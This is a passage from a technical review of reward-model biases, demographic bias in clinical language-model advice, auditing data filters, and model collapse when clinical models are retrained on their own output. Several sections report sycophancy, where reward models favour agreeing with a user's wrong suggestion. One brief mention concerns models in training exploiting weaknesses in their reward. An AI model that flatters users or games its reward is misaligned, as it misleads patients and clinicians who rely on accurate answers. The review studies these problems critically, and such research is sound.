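Clinicians' preferences are also an imperfect guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians, who compared pairs of answers from 13 language models and also rated the answers for safety and accuracy. In 5,168 comparisons with enough data, clinicians rarely preferred an answer they had rated less safe (4.0%) or less accurate (2.1%). But in another 42% they had given both answers the same safety rating, so something other than the safety rating must have decided the vote.

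Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than safety and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, but completeness is partly a medical quality, since an incomplete answer can leave out a warning. The two sets of features also overlap considerably. The results therefore suggest that preferences often contain no information about safety, which is a weaker claim than saying that clinicians prefer dangerous answers.

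The most detailed audit of trained reward models, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), used general questions instead of medical ones. It tested five models, including the leader on a standard reward-model benchmark. To test for length bias, it compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of similar length, and then with padded correct answers almost three times as long. The oldest model favoured the padded answers, but several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias.

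All five reward models penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the answer was wrong, they still preferred the version without the hedge. In a radiology report, "possibly malignant" may be the most accurate description of a shadow, but a reward model with this bias could prefer a report that states with certainty that the shadow is or is not malignant.

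Fein and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, a tendency to favour agreement with the user. They used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without help, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the average scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average slightly more often when the user applied more pressure, for example by asking "Are you sure?" A medical dataset could include many prompts like these, such as a patient insisting that chest pain is only indigestion.

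A reward model can also favour the writing style of particular language models. The correlations between reward and style were weak on average, about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This would affect a filter that compares output from several generators, as in MedGUIDE, where 14 models wrote the patient histories.

### Dialect and demographic identity

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often gave those texts lower scores.

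A newer audit, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), found a less consistent pattern when it tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English. Eight showed a significant difference in scores between the dialects, but it was small, and its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher for standard English in algorithm problems and for African American English in logic and planning problems.

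Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. A constant score gap between dialects does not affect best-of-N selection, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same question. But if a developer pools responses to different prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, the way a patient writes could affect whether the answer stays in the training data.

A reward model can look neutral about social stereotypes on average while having biases in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one that reversed the stereotype. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, preferred the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but in 64% of the pairs about gender and 43% of those about race. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes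 and none significantly preferred the reverse.

A second test for gender bias, using sentences that were identical except for a pronoun or another gendered word, gave different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between the male and female versions, although it had preferred the stereotype in 67% of the gender pairs in the other test. Adding an explicit instruction to the prompt raised Skywork-8B's preference for the female version from 27% of pairs to 39%. A model's rank on the standard benchmark didn't predict the size of its gender bias.

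*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the person shown predict the scores of image reward models. It concludes that selecting data with these models also filters it by demographic group. However, the image pairs often differed in other ways, such as earrings or the background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that simple audits with synthetic pairs can get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong. Text is easier to control, because an auditor can change one word in a patient's record and leave the rest alone.

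### When only the patient's description changes

Researchers have used this method on a large scale to test language models' advice. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions, which varied the patient's background but kept the clinical details the same, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

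According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They were six to seven times as likely to recommend a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

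Newer models also change their advice when the prompt includes demographic details. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* compared assessments of dental X-rays with and without these details, making 7,050 comparisons per model. The diagnosis differed in 14.1% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates don't show which patients received worse advice. They may also include random variation, since a model can give two different answers to the same prompt.

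*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, used 19 clinical cases in 32 demographic versions and ran every prompt 25 times. The repeated runs let researchers compare differences between groups with the ordinary variation between runs.

All these tests measured the models that write the advice, not the reward models that might filter it. A filter can reduce a generator's bias, leave it unchanged or increase it. Suppose a generator recommends an unnecessary mental health assessment in 60% of its candidate answers for one group of patients and 10% for another, and the developer keeps the best of four candidates for each patient.

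| What the reward model prefers | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference about the assessment | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Answers without the assessment | 13% | under 1% | 13 points |
| Answers with the assessment | 97% | 34% | 63 points |

In the last row, the reward model might score answers higher when they include the assessment because it makes them look thorough. The model scores both groups the same way, yet the gap between them grows. An audit that only checked whether the reward model treats groups equally would miss the growing gap.

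An auditor could test a medical reward model directly by scoring two answers, one with the assessment and one without, then changing only the patient's description in the prompt and scoring them again. If the difference between the two scores changes, the reward model's preference between the answers depends on the patient's identity. The reward-model audits by Fein and colleagues, Yang, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test this on clinical cases.

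### A worked audit

The previous section's example can illustrate an audit. It compared two equally large groups of patients, A and B, with A's average score 0.3 standard deviations higher. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a filter that keeps the top half of all reports has its threshold midway between the averages, 0.15 below A's and 0.15 above B's. It therefore keeps 56% of A's reports and 44% of B's. The table adds the results for stricter filters.

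| Share of all reports kept | Kept from group A | Kept from group B | Mix after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 56.0% | 44.0% | 56/44 |
| A quarter | 29.7% | 20.3% | 59/41 |
| A tenth | 12.6% | 7.4% | 63/37 |
| A hundredth | 1.4% | 0.6% | 69/31 |

An auditor can fairly easily detect a gap of 0.3 with 200 reports from each group, because the standard error of the difference is 0.1, a third of the gap. With only 50 reports from each group, the standard error is 0.2, and the auditor could easily mistake the gap for chance.

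Even when two groups have the same average score, a filter can keep more reports from one than the other. Suppose group B's scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1. A filter that keeps the top half would treat the groups equally. One that keeps the top tenth would take 62% of its reports from group A and 38% from group B, because fewer of B's reports have very high scores. That split is nearly as unequal as the one caused by the gap in averages. An auditor should therefore apply the developer's selection rule and count how many reports remain from each group.

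Rare findings require far more data. If a finding occurs in one record in 1,000, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a finding appears in 1 in 1,000 records, a random sample needs at least 2,995 records (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), rounded up) to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A random sample the size of *Med-RewardBench* would have a 36% chance of containing none. One case is not enough to estimate how often the filter rejects the finding. An auditor who wanted about 200 cases would need around 200,000 random records.

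Searching for the finding first is more efficient. An auditor could collect 200 confirmed cases from hospital archives, match them with 200 ordinary records of similar quality, and run both sets through the filter. If the filter kept 50% of the ordinary records and 35% of the rare ones, the 15-point difference would be about three times its standard error. This works only for findings the auditor thinks to look for.

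### Corrections to the filter

Ranking the reports within each group restores the balance between groups, but in the example with different averages, it sets the acceptance threshold 0.3 lower for reports about group B than for those about group A. This is a good correction if the reward model underrates reports about group B, but it lets in more bad reports if the generator writes worse ones about that group.

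Ranking within groups also becomes impractical when there are many groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and 100 diagnoses make 4,000 combinations. A pool of 10,000 reports would contain an average of 2.5 per combination, and none for many of the rare ones.

Using several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. If four models make independent random errors, averaging their scores halves the typical error, but any bias they share remains. In the pronoun test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, six of the 16 dedicated reward models favoured male versions and four favoured female ones, so averaging might cancel part of that bias. It would not remove the preference for gender stereotypes, because none of the 16 significantly favoured versions that went against them. Many reward models also share a base model or have related training data, which makes shared errors more likely.

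Researchers can use paired texts to correct a reward model as well as to test it. Fein and colleagues took pairs that differed only in one feature, such as length or a hedging phrase, and recorded the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before giving a score. They averaged the difference in activations between the two texts in each pair to get a direction in activation space. They then removed the part of each activation along this direction, without retraining the model.

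The method reduced length bias and the penalty for hedging. In a best-of-N test with 64 candidates per mathematics question, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct selections rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones. Fein and colleagues expect fairness to be similarly difficult but did not test the method on demographic differences.

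In medicine, removing all demographic information would also be a mistake. Sex and age can affect which diagnoses are likely and which drugs are safe, so some scores should change when a patient's sex or age does. Clinicians would first have to decide which pairs of records should receive equal scores.

Other researchers have tried to correct sycophancy during or after training:

- *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trained reward models on data in which agreement was artificially linked to correctness. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, while the corrected one stayed within five percentage points of a model trained on unbiased data.
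- *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built its reward from separate written criteria, which made it possible to see that the model had learned to reward sycophancy and to penalise it instead. Language models trained with the penalty became less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a model in training may then exploit a different weakness in the reward. An audit should therefore repeat all its tests after each correction.

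Clinicians can also correct preference votes before a reward model learns from them. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever the clinician had rated the losing answer as safer or more accurate. This changed the ranking of the 13 language models, but the researchers didn't train a reward model on the corrected votes. Few votes contradicted the clinician's ratings in this way, and the method leaves the many votes between equally safe answers unchanged.

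Expert review of rejected samples could find errors that don't appear in the data the filter keeps, but the audits described above did not test it. Random checks would probably miss the rarest cases. Suppose a filter rejects 9,000 of 10,000 reports, and a doctor reads 300 of the rejected ones and finds none that should have been kept. As many as 1% of the rejected reports, or 90, could still be good. A finding that occurs once in 1,000 reports would appear in only about ten of the 10,000, so the filter could have removed every one of them. Reviewers would be more likely to find such errors if they concentrated on rejected reports that mention uncommon diagnoses or that received very different scores from different judges. Two doctors should read the borderline reports, given how often physicians disagreed in HealthBench.

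## Experiments that retrain clinical models on their own output

Auditing a filter can expose its errors, but showing how generated records affect a clinical model requires training it on them repeatedly. The main experiment of this kind is reported in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Without real data or filtering, the models lost almost all their vocabulary and most of their ability to report serious findings within four rounds. Adding real data prevented much of the damage. Filtering helped with images but did little for text, although the abstract suggests otherwise.

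The paper appeared as a preprint on 19 January 2026. A limited search found no journal version or independent replication, which matters because several of the paper's figures contradict each other.

### How the loops worked

Each experiment began with a baseline model trained on real records. That model generated a new dataset of about the same size, and the next model trained only on this generated data, which nobody had corrected. The cycle ran for four rounds. In the text experiments, every round restarted from the original pretrained model, so only the data carried over.

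| Task | Model | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports, without seeing the X-ray | GPT-2 | 216,307 reports |
| Writing discharge instructions from diagnoses and drug lists | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | 9,464 records |
| Writing notes from several specialties | GPT-2 | 632 notes |
| Writing glaucoma records | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 800 records |
| Writing reports from chest X-rays | R2GenGPT, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 | 9,781 X-rays with reports |
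| Generating chest X-rays | a diffusion model | 5,534 X-rays |

The glaucoma records came from Beijing Tongren Hospital. The X-rays, their reports and the discharge records came from MIMIC, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

He et al. analysed more than 800,000 generated items and concluded that models drift toward generic patients regardless of architecture. But most of those items must be short radiology reports generated by GPT-2, because the other experiments were far smaller. Qwen3-8B, the most recent language model in the study, generated 1,000 records per round.

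### Reports that stopped describing the X-ray

In a GPT-2 experiment with 5,000 radiology reports per round, the vocabulary of the generated reports fell from 6,025 different words to 62, and the number of different medical terms fell from 68 to 18. Perplexity on real reports rose 39-fold, from about 5.4 to 211.5, while perplexity on the model's own output was only 1.08. This means the model could predict almost every next word in its own reports but was very poor at predicting the words in radiologists' reports. A figure caption in the paper gives the starting vocabulary as 3,611 words, but the loss exceeds 98% with either number.

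The R2GenGPT experiment is a harder test of the idea. A model that writes without patient data as input has little to keep its text varied, but R2GenGPT received the same real X-rays in every round, and only the reports it trained on were generated. An image encoder turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, which a small connecting layer passed to Llama 2. Training changed only about five million parameters on the image side and left Llama 2 fixed.

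The real X-rays did not prevent collapse. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at the start to 0.9% after four rounds, or roughly 90 out of 9,781. The vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. The image side had probably learned to pass nearly the same signal to Llama 2 for every patient. Llama 2 itself had not changed, so it cannot have lost the missing words.

Report length stayed at about 68 words, which He and colleagues contrast with the loss of content. However, their settings forced every report to contain between 80 and 120 tokens, so the average length could not have changed much, and a hospital monitoring it would not have detected the loss.

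R2GenGPT generated its reports with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, and this probably sped up the collapse. For example, an X-ray might show a little fluid around the lung, and the model might give 60% probability to a normal report and 40% to one that mentions the fluid. Beam search would produce the normal report. The next model would then train on this X-ray paired only with a normal report, so the mention of fluid would be lost after one round. Random sampling would have kept it in about 40% of such cases.

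### False reassurance

He and colleagues tracked five findings they class as life-threatening: pneumothorax (air that makes a lung collapse), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), pulmonary oedema and an enlarged heart. The model's average detection rate for these findings fell from 80% at baseline to 8% after four rounds of retraining. The false reassurance rate, the share of reports that declared no acute finding when one of these conditions was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

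The 40.3% false reassurance rate probably understates the danger to a patient with one of these conditions. By the last round, 95.2% of all reports called the X-ray normal, and the model missed 92% of the critical findings. If the rate covered only reports on seriously ill patients, it should be much closer to those figures. The paper's wording is unclear, but the rate may be a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients, or it may count only reports that used an explicit phrase such as "no acute findings".

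The hallucination rate stayed near 20%, so the growing problem was omission. A busy doctor may look at the X-ray again if the report describes a tumour that isn't there, but has no reason to if the report leaves out a real one.

All of these results depend on a program that searched the reports for keywords and compared the reports with labels from CheXpert, another automated system. No radiologist re-read the X-rays to establish what they showed.

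### Figures that contradict each other

The paper reports that pneumothorax detection fell from 82% to 30%, but also that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, with the model diagnosing collapsed lungs in nearly every patient. The second claim is hard to believe because the X-ray was described as normal in 95.2% of the same reports.

A likely explanation is that the second count included every report containing the word "pneumothorax", even in phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Normal radiology reports often include a sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax." If the model wrote that sentence in 95.2% of its reports, those reports would count both as normal and as mentioning pneumothorax. This would also explain why the hallucination rate did not rise. The paper's results for pleural effusion conflict in a similar way, staying stable in one analysis and falling from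 83% to almost zero in another.

Even the 30% may be too high. To calculate the detection rates, the program looked for a negation in the 30 characters before each keyword. In the example sentence, "No" is within that range of "pleural effusion" but more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax". The program would therefore miss the negation and count the sentence as a positive finding of pneumothorax. That could be why pneumothorax seemed to persist more than the other four findings.

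The paper also contradicts itself on how far the clinical safety score falls, giving 55% in a figure caption and 70% in the text. The score is the average of three parts: detection of critical findings, the share of reports without hallucinations, and the usefulness of the report. In the caption it drops from 0.843 to 0.381, a fall of 55%. This must be the correct figure, because a 70% fall would leave a score of 0.25, while 8% detection and 80% of reports free of hallucinations would give 0.29 even if every report were useless.

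The paper also gives the baseline share of normal reports as 60% in one place and 40.1% in another. One of these is probably the share of abnormal reports, since the two add up to about 100%. None of these errors reverses the main result, but they make it unwise to quote a number from the paper without checking it against the others.

### Generated X-rays and the patients in them

For the image experiment, He and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 128×128-pixel greyscale X-rays. FID (lower is better) rose from 22.9 in the first round to 51.3, 78.8 and 115.9 in the next three.

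Common findings were best preserved. Enlarged hearts, partly collapsed lung tissue and effusions kept roughly the same share; an automated classifier had detected each in more than half of the original images. Consolidation and pneumonia became much less common. The abstract lists effusions among the "rare but critical findings" that vanish, but effusion was the second most common finding in this dataset, at 58%.

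The share of men in the generated images rose from 53.2% to 69.5%, and the ages clustered around 60. Chance cannot explain the 16-point rise in the share of men, because random sampling with 5,534 images per round would typically shift that share by only about 1.3 percentage points over four rounds.

Some of the shift could still be measurement error. The generator didn't label its images with age or sex, so a program must have estimated both from the pictures. Programs that estimate age tend to guess near the average when a picture is unclear, and these pictures became less clear with every round. The same doubt applies to the CelebA result from Wyllie and colleagues.

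He and colleagues also tested whether the generated X-rays were useful for training a diagnostic classifier. They trained one classifier on 5,000 generated X-rays and another on 5,000 real ones, then tested both on 500 real X-rays. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was lower for the classifier trained on generated X-rays, by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both effusions and fractures. Adding 4,000 generated X-rays to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance.

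This seems to conflict with the improvements that Ktena and colleagues obtained from generated X-rays, but they trained their generator on about 200,000 real X-rays and specified which diagnosis it should depict. The generator here was trained on 5,534 small images and took no instructions, so it could not produce extra examples of a chosen disease.

### What physicians had to rewrite

Two board-certified physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they considered them clinically acceptable. Each model in the chain had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which model had written which. Unlike in the other experiments, "Generation 1" here is the model trained on real summaries. The table instead counts rounds of training on generated data.

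| Training data | Share of text changed | Share of generated text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| Generated, first round | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| Generated, second and third rounds | 87.6% on average | below 22% |

The first round's 65.4% lies within the 95% confidence interval for the baseline (46.9% to 66.7%), so only the second round showed a clear deterioration. The two physicians' measurements agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations of 0.71 for the text changed and 0.75 for the text kept, where 1 is perfect agreement.

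The baseline was already poor. Even with training only on real summaries, more than half the text in the model's drafts needed changing, so the tool would save a hospital little time. If the summaries came from the same setup as the discharge-instruction experiment, as the methods section suggests, the model was given only the diagnoses and drug lists, and nothing about what happened during the patient's stay. A current model with access to the whole record would start from a much better baseline, and might decline more slowly or for a different reason.

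He and colleagues argue that their evaluation disproves the assumption that human review will catch bad output, because fluent text can get past a hurried reader. But their physicians caught the bad output and rewrote nearly all of it. The argument may be right, but this experiment does not support it because it did not include hurried or casual review. No one trained a model on the corrected summaries, which would have better resembled a hospital where doctors edit and sign each draft.

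### Real data and larger datasets as remedies

He and colleagues tested all the remedies for text on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, starting from the same baseline model. They kept each training set at 5,000 reports and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the generated reports with real ones, which they sampled again in every round.

Using 25% real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity. After four rounds, perplexity on real reports had risen from a baseline of 5.4 to 211.5 with no real data, but only to 8.19 with 25% real data, 6.81 with 50% and 6.21 with 75%.

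The generated text did not recover in the same way:

| Training data after four rounds | Perplexity on real reports | Vocabulary of generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, all real | about 5.4 | 6,025 words |
| No real data | 211.5 | 62 words |
| No real data, growing dataset | 346.6 | 84 words |
| 25% real data | 8.19 | 43 words |
| 25% real data, filtered | 8.09 | 93 words |

With 25% real data, the model predicted real reports almost as well as the baseline did, yet its own reports used fewer distinct words than those of the model with no real data. This is odd because a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would write something like a real report about a quarter of the time, which would take thousands of distinct words. The sampling settings may have removed the variety, since they favoured probable words and allowed only the top 50 candidates at each step. The vocabulary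 count may also have come from a small sample of reports.

Whatever the reason, a model can still predict rare terms in real notes but stop using them in the notes it generates, much as the face generator in the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues stopped adding glasses. A hospital that tested only how well the model predicts real notes would have missed this loss.

Real data slowed the decline in image quality, but its effect on patient groups was less regular. He and colleagues measured the change in age by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of years patients' ages would have to shift for two age distributions to match. It was 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. With 50% real data, the share of men was 52.6%, the closest it came to its original value. A distance of 7.6 years is large for a training set that was three quarters real, which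 adds to the suspicion that the age estimates were unreliable.

Generating more reports did not prevent the model's collapse, but it did not clearly harm the model either. One version of the text experiment used no real reports and increased the number of generated ones from 5,000 to 25,000 by the fourth round. He and colleagues conclude that this accelerated the collapse, because mean perplexity was 346.6, compared with 211.5 for the fixed-size dataset. But the standard deviation of the lower figure was 209, almost as large as the mean, so the difference may be noise. The larger dataset also had a slightly larger vocabulary (84 words against 62) and slightly more medical terms (30 against 18).

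In the image version, the number of generated X-rays per round grew from 500 to 2,500. After four rounds, FID was about 172, compared with 192 when the number stayed at 500. Men made up 74.2% of the images in both cases.

### A filter based on distance

He and colleagues call the third remedy quality-aware filtering. For text, a separate, larger GPT-2 model converted each report into a list of 1,280 numbers by averaging its internal representations of the report's tokens. The filter then measured how far each generated report was from its ten nearest real reports and kept the closest 75%. Among the real reports, it instead favored the half that were most unlike the others. The filter did not use a reward model, and no doctor's ratings influenced the selection.

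With 25% real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, or from 0.7% to 1.5% of the original 6,025, and the density of medical terms from 48.8% of the baseline to 64.7%. He and colleagues stress that the vocabulary more than doubled, but so little of the original remained that the abstract's statement that real data with filtering "effectively preserves diversity" is wrong for text. Perplexity on real reports hardly changed, at 8.09 with the filter and 8.19 without it.

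Even the small gain may not have come from filtering the generated reports. The filtered training set also contained more unusual real reports, which add unusual words. Separating the two effects would have required another run that selected unusual real reports without filtering the generated ones.

The paper's claim about confidence has a similar weakness. He and colleagues divide a model's perplexity on real reports by its perplexity on its own output and call the result a confidence gap. Filtering reduced the gap from 5.5 to 5.1, about 7%. But another passage gives a gap of 7.7 for the same unfiltered model, because it lists the perplexity on the model's own output as 1.06 instead of 1.49. Comparing 7.7 with the filtered model's 5.1 would make the reduction look like about a third.

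For images, the filter improved quality by 40% after four rounds with 25% real data, almost matching an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data. This is useful where real X-rays are scarce, although 75% real data still gave better protection. The 40% figure may overstate the improvement, because the filter scored images partly with the same Inception features that FID uses. Selecting images on those features tends to improve FID, even if a radiologist would see a smaller difference.

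The image filter scored images by combining the Inception features with measures of contrast and edge sharpness, then discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, described as redundant, low in information or degraded. Removing redundant images favours variety, but the text filter kept the reports closest to real ones, which favours typical text, so the two results should not count as evidence for a single method.

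The experiments did not test the remedies on R2GenGPT, the model that produced the false reassurance figures. They measured the remedies' effects on vocabulary, perplexity, image quality and patient mix, so it is unknown whether any remedy would have reduced false reassurance. The discussion section still describes filtering combined with real data as the only strategy that maintained diagnostic integrity.

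### Why closeness to real data can exclude unusual patients

A filter that scores each generated report by its average distance to the ten nearest real reports disadvantages any condition with fewer than ten real examples. Suppose that reports on the same condition lie 0.05 apart in the embedding and reports on different conditions lie 0.20 apart. An accurate generated report on a common condition has ten neighbours at 0.05, for an average of 0.05. An equally accurate report on a condition with only three real examples has three neighbours at 0.05 and seven at 0.20, for an average of 0.155, so the filter would score it as about three times as far from the real data.

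The same applies to unusual combinations. A report on heart failure in a 25-year-old may not resemble other heart failure reports, which mostly describe old people, or other reports on young adults, which are mostly normal. Using reference records from a single hospital would add the problem that Qiao and colleagues found with local data.

The filter can let through the most important error, a falsely reassuring report. A typical report in this dataset had about 65 words, and the embedding is an average over all of them, so changing "small pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax" alters one word and barely moves the average. The false report would be very close to thousands of real normal reports and would pass easily.

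Choosing unusual real reports partly makes up for this and is the most promising part of the design. However, it can only protect conditions that the hospital has on record, and some unusual reports are misfiled documents or garbled text. Another option is to select generated samples for variety. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) does this with an entropy-based selection rule, but not for clinical records, where some of the added variety could be errors.

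### From a closed loop to a hospital

He et al. acknowledge that they studied an accelerated loop and that contamination in real systems may be more gradual. Experiments on general text have also shown that full replacement is the harshest case. If a hospital had ten years of human-written notes and added one year of entirely generated notes per round, 71% of its data would still be real after four rounds. That is close to the condition with 75% real data, in which perplexity rose from 5.4 to 6.2, compared with 211.5 under full replacement. A developer who trained only on the latest year of notes, perhaps to keep up with current practice, would be much closer to full replacement.

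Repeated training passes and restrictive sampling also favoured rapid collapse. Where the paper gives a number, the models were trained for between five and 20 passes over each generated dataset. Sumit and colleagues had traced narrowing to these same two causes. A developer could change both without collecting new patient records, but the study did not vary either.

It is unclear how the small size of the models affects these results. Larger models contain more medical knowledge before fine-tuning, which might slow the disappearance of rare terms. In the tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, loss under replacement rose slightly less for the larger of their very small models. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that larger models are more prone to amplify collapse, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The experiments with Qwen3-8B and R2GenGPT show that collapse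 also occurs in models larger than GPT-2, but they provide little evidence about the much larger models that hospitals can now buy, particularly when doctors correct the drafts.

### Other evidence on clinical loops

Few other studies have retrained a clinical generator on its own output, and related work mostly covers one part of the loop. *Generating Brain MRI with StyleGAN2-ADA* trained a generator once on real brain scans. Expert radiologists could mistake the generated scans for real ones, but the scans did not cover the full variety of the real data, and a larger training set alone did not fix this. A generator can therefore lose variety even when it trains only on real scans, and a second model trained on its output would start from that narrower range.

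Rare findings may be especially vulnerable to filtering because generators draw them badly. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists tried to identify generated X-rays showing four kinds of abnormality. They were best at spotting generated images of pneumothorax, probably because its main sign is a very fine line at the edge of the lung. A filter that rewards realism would tend to reject such images, leaving fewer examples of pneumothorax for the next round of training.

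Sources differ on how soon damage appears. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* reports that the risk usually arises after more than three rounds of training on generated images. But in the X-ray experiment by He and colleagues, FID more than doubled between the first and second rounds. The number of safe rounds probably depends on the generator and the amount of real data, so a fixed limit of three would be arbitrary.

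Counting diagnoses may also fail to reveal model collapse. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Between rounds, they added noise to some of the generated samples, which pushed images of other items into the "bag" category and made the images of bags less typical. Similarly, a stable number of generated X-rays labelled "effusion" could hide a decline in those that clearly show one.

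The same paper describes a way to estimate the risk with less computation than running hundreds of six-round chains. Its method measures how a model responds to one round of training from many different starting mixtures, then combines the results mathematically to forecast the probability that the core of a rare category falls below half its original share. For nine simple generators, these forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For a tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, the error was 16.4 points. Nobody has yet tried the method on clinical data, where defining the core of a rare disease would be a medical decision.

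Older research concerns models that predict a diagnosis instead of writing text. George Alexandru Adam and colleagues published studies of feedback loops in healthcare in 2020 and of error amplification in updated models in 2022, both cited in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024). In such a loop, a model's prediction influences what the doctor records, and that record later serves as a label for retraining. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warns that this can increase false positives. The R2GenGPT loop instead led to more missed disease. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines how excess diagnoses and padding in AI-written notes affect the language models that later process those notes.

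The direction of the error thus depends on the task and on how the model produces its output. If a training loop already overdiagnoses, a reward model or distance filter tuned to prevent false reassurance could make it worse. The experiments that mixed in real data do not support the general claim in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical viewpoint, that collapse from recursive training is inevitable and irreversible. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, which discusses computer models of individual patients, suggests that developers permanently set aside a collection of real cases and never train on it. If the collection included enough confirmed examples of rare conditions, developers could use it to detect drift toward either false reassurance or overdiagnosis.

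## Medical models trained on generated and filtered data

Developers who train medical models on generated data usually report that the models improve. Their training conditions are less severe than those in the loops that He and colleagues built, because a stronger or frozen model normally writes the data, and the data is checked before training. Hardly any developers measured how much the check contributed. In RSIMed, a recent system, accuracy on rare diseases rose by 18 percentage points, but most of that gain was possible without generated questions.

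### How RSIMed writes and checks its own questions

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records in the MIMIC collection. A proposer writes questions, a validator checks them, a solver learns to answer them, and a judge grades the answers. Only the solver is trained. The other three are frozen copies of the base model, so the proposer cannot deteriorate from round to round as the report generators in the previous section did.

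Each question starts from a real training record, which the proposer is given without the final diagnosis. The proposer writes ten search queries, on topics such as disease mechanisms and atypical presentations, and retrieves the 16 closest passages for each from an index of 57 million entries, mostly PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia articles. It then writes a question and a reference answer based on these passages. Its prompt also contains similar earlier questions, how often the solver got them right, and the solver's recent accuracy. If that accuracy is above 50%, the proposer tries to write harder questions.

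The 50% target follows from the training method. The solver answers each question eight times, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to how each answer's reward r compares with the other seven:

adjustment = (r − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If all eight rewards are equal, the solver learns nothing from the question. If one answer is right and seven are equally wrong, the right answer's adjustment is seven times as large as that of each wrong one. The method can therefore strengthen an uncommon correct answer quickly, if the judge scores it as correct.

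Before a question enters the training pool, the validator retrieves three more passages and rejects the question if it is incoherent or if the passages directly contradict its answer. It accepts the question if the evidence is inconclusive, if the search finds nothing, or if the check fails to return a verdict. Dai and colleagues chose this lenient rule to keep the questions varied. The rule lets through accurate questions about rare diseases, but wrong answers about these diseases also get through more easily because there is less literature to contradict them.

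The judge's reward is a weighted sum in which each part is at most 1:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The answer matches the reference word for word, ignoring formatting | 0.20 |
| The answer names the same disease | 0.10 |
| The answer is as specific as the reference | 0.05 |
| Grade for the answer, from 1 to 5, divided by 5 | 0.25 |
| Grade for the reasoning, from 1 to 5, divided by 5 | 0.15 |
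| The final answer is in the required format | 0.20 |
| Similarity to the reference, measured with embeddings | 0.05 |

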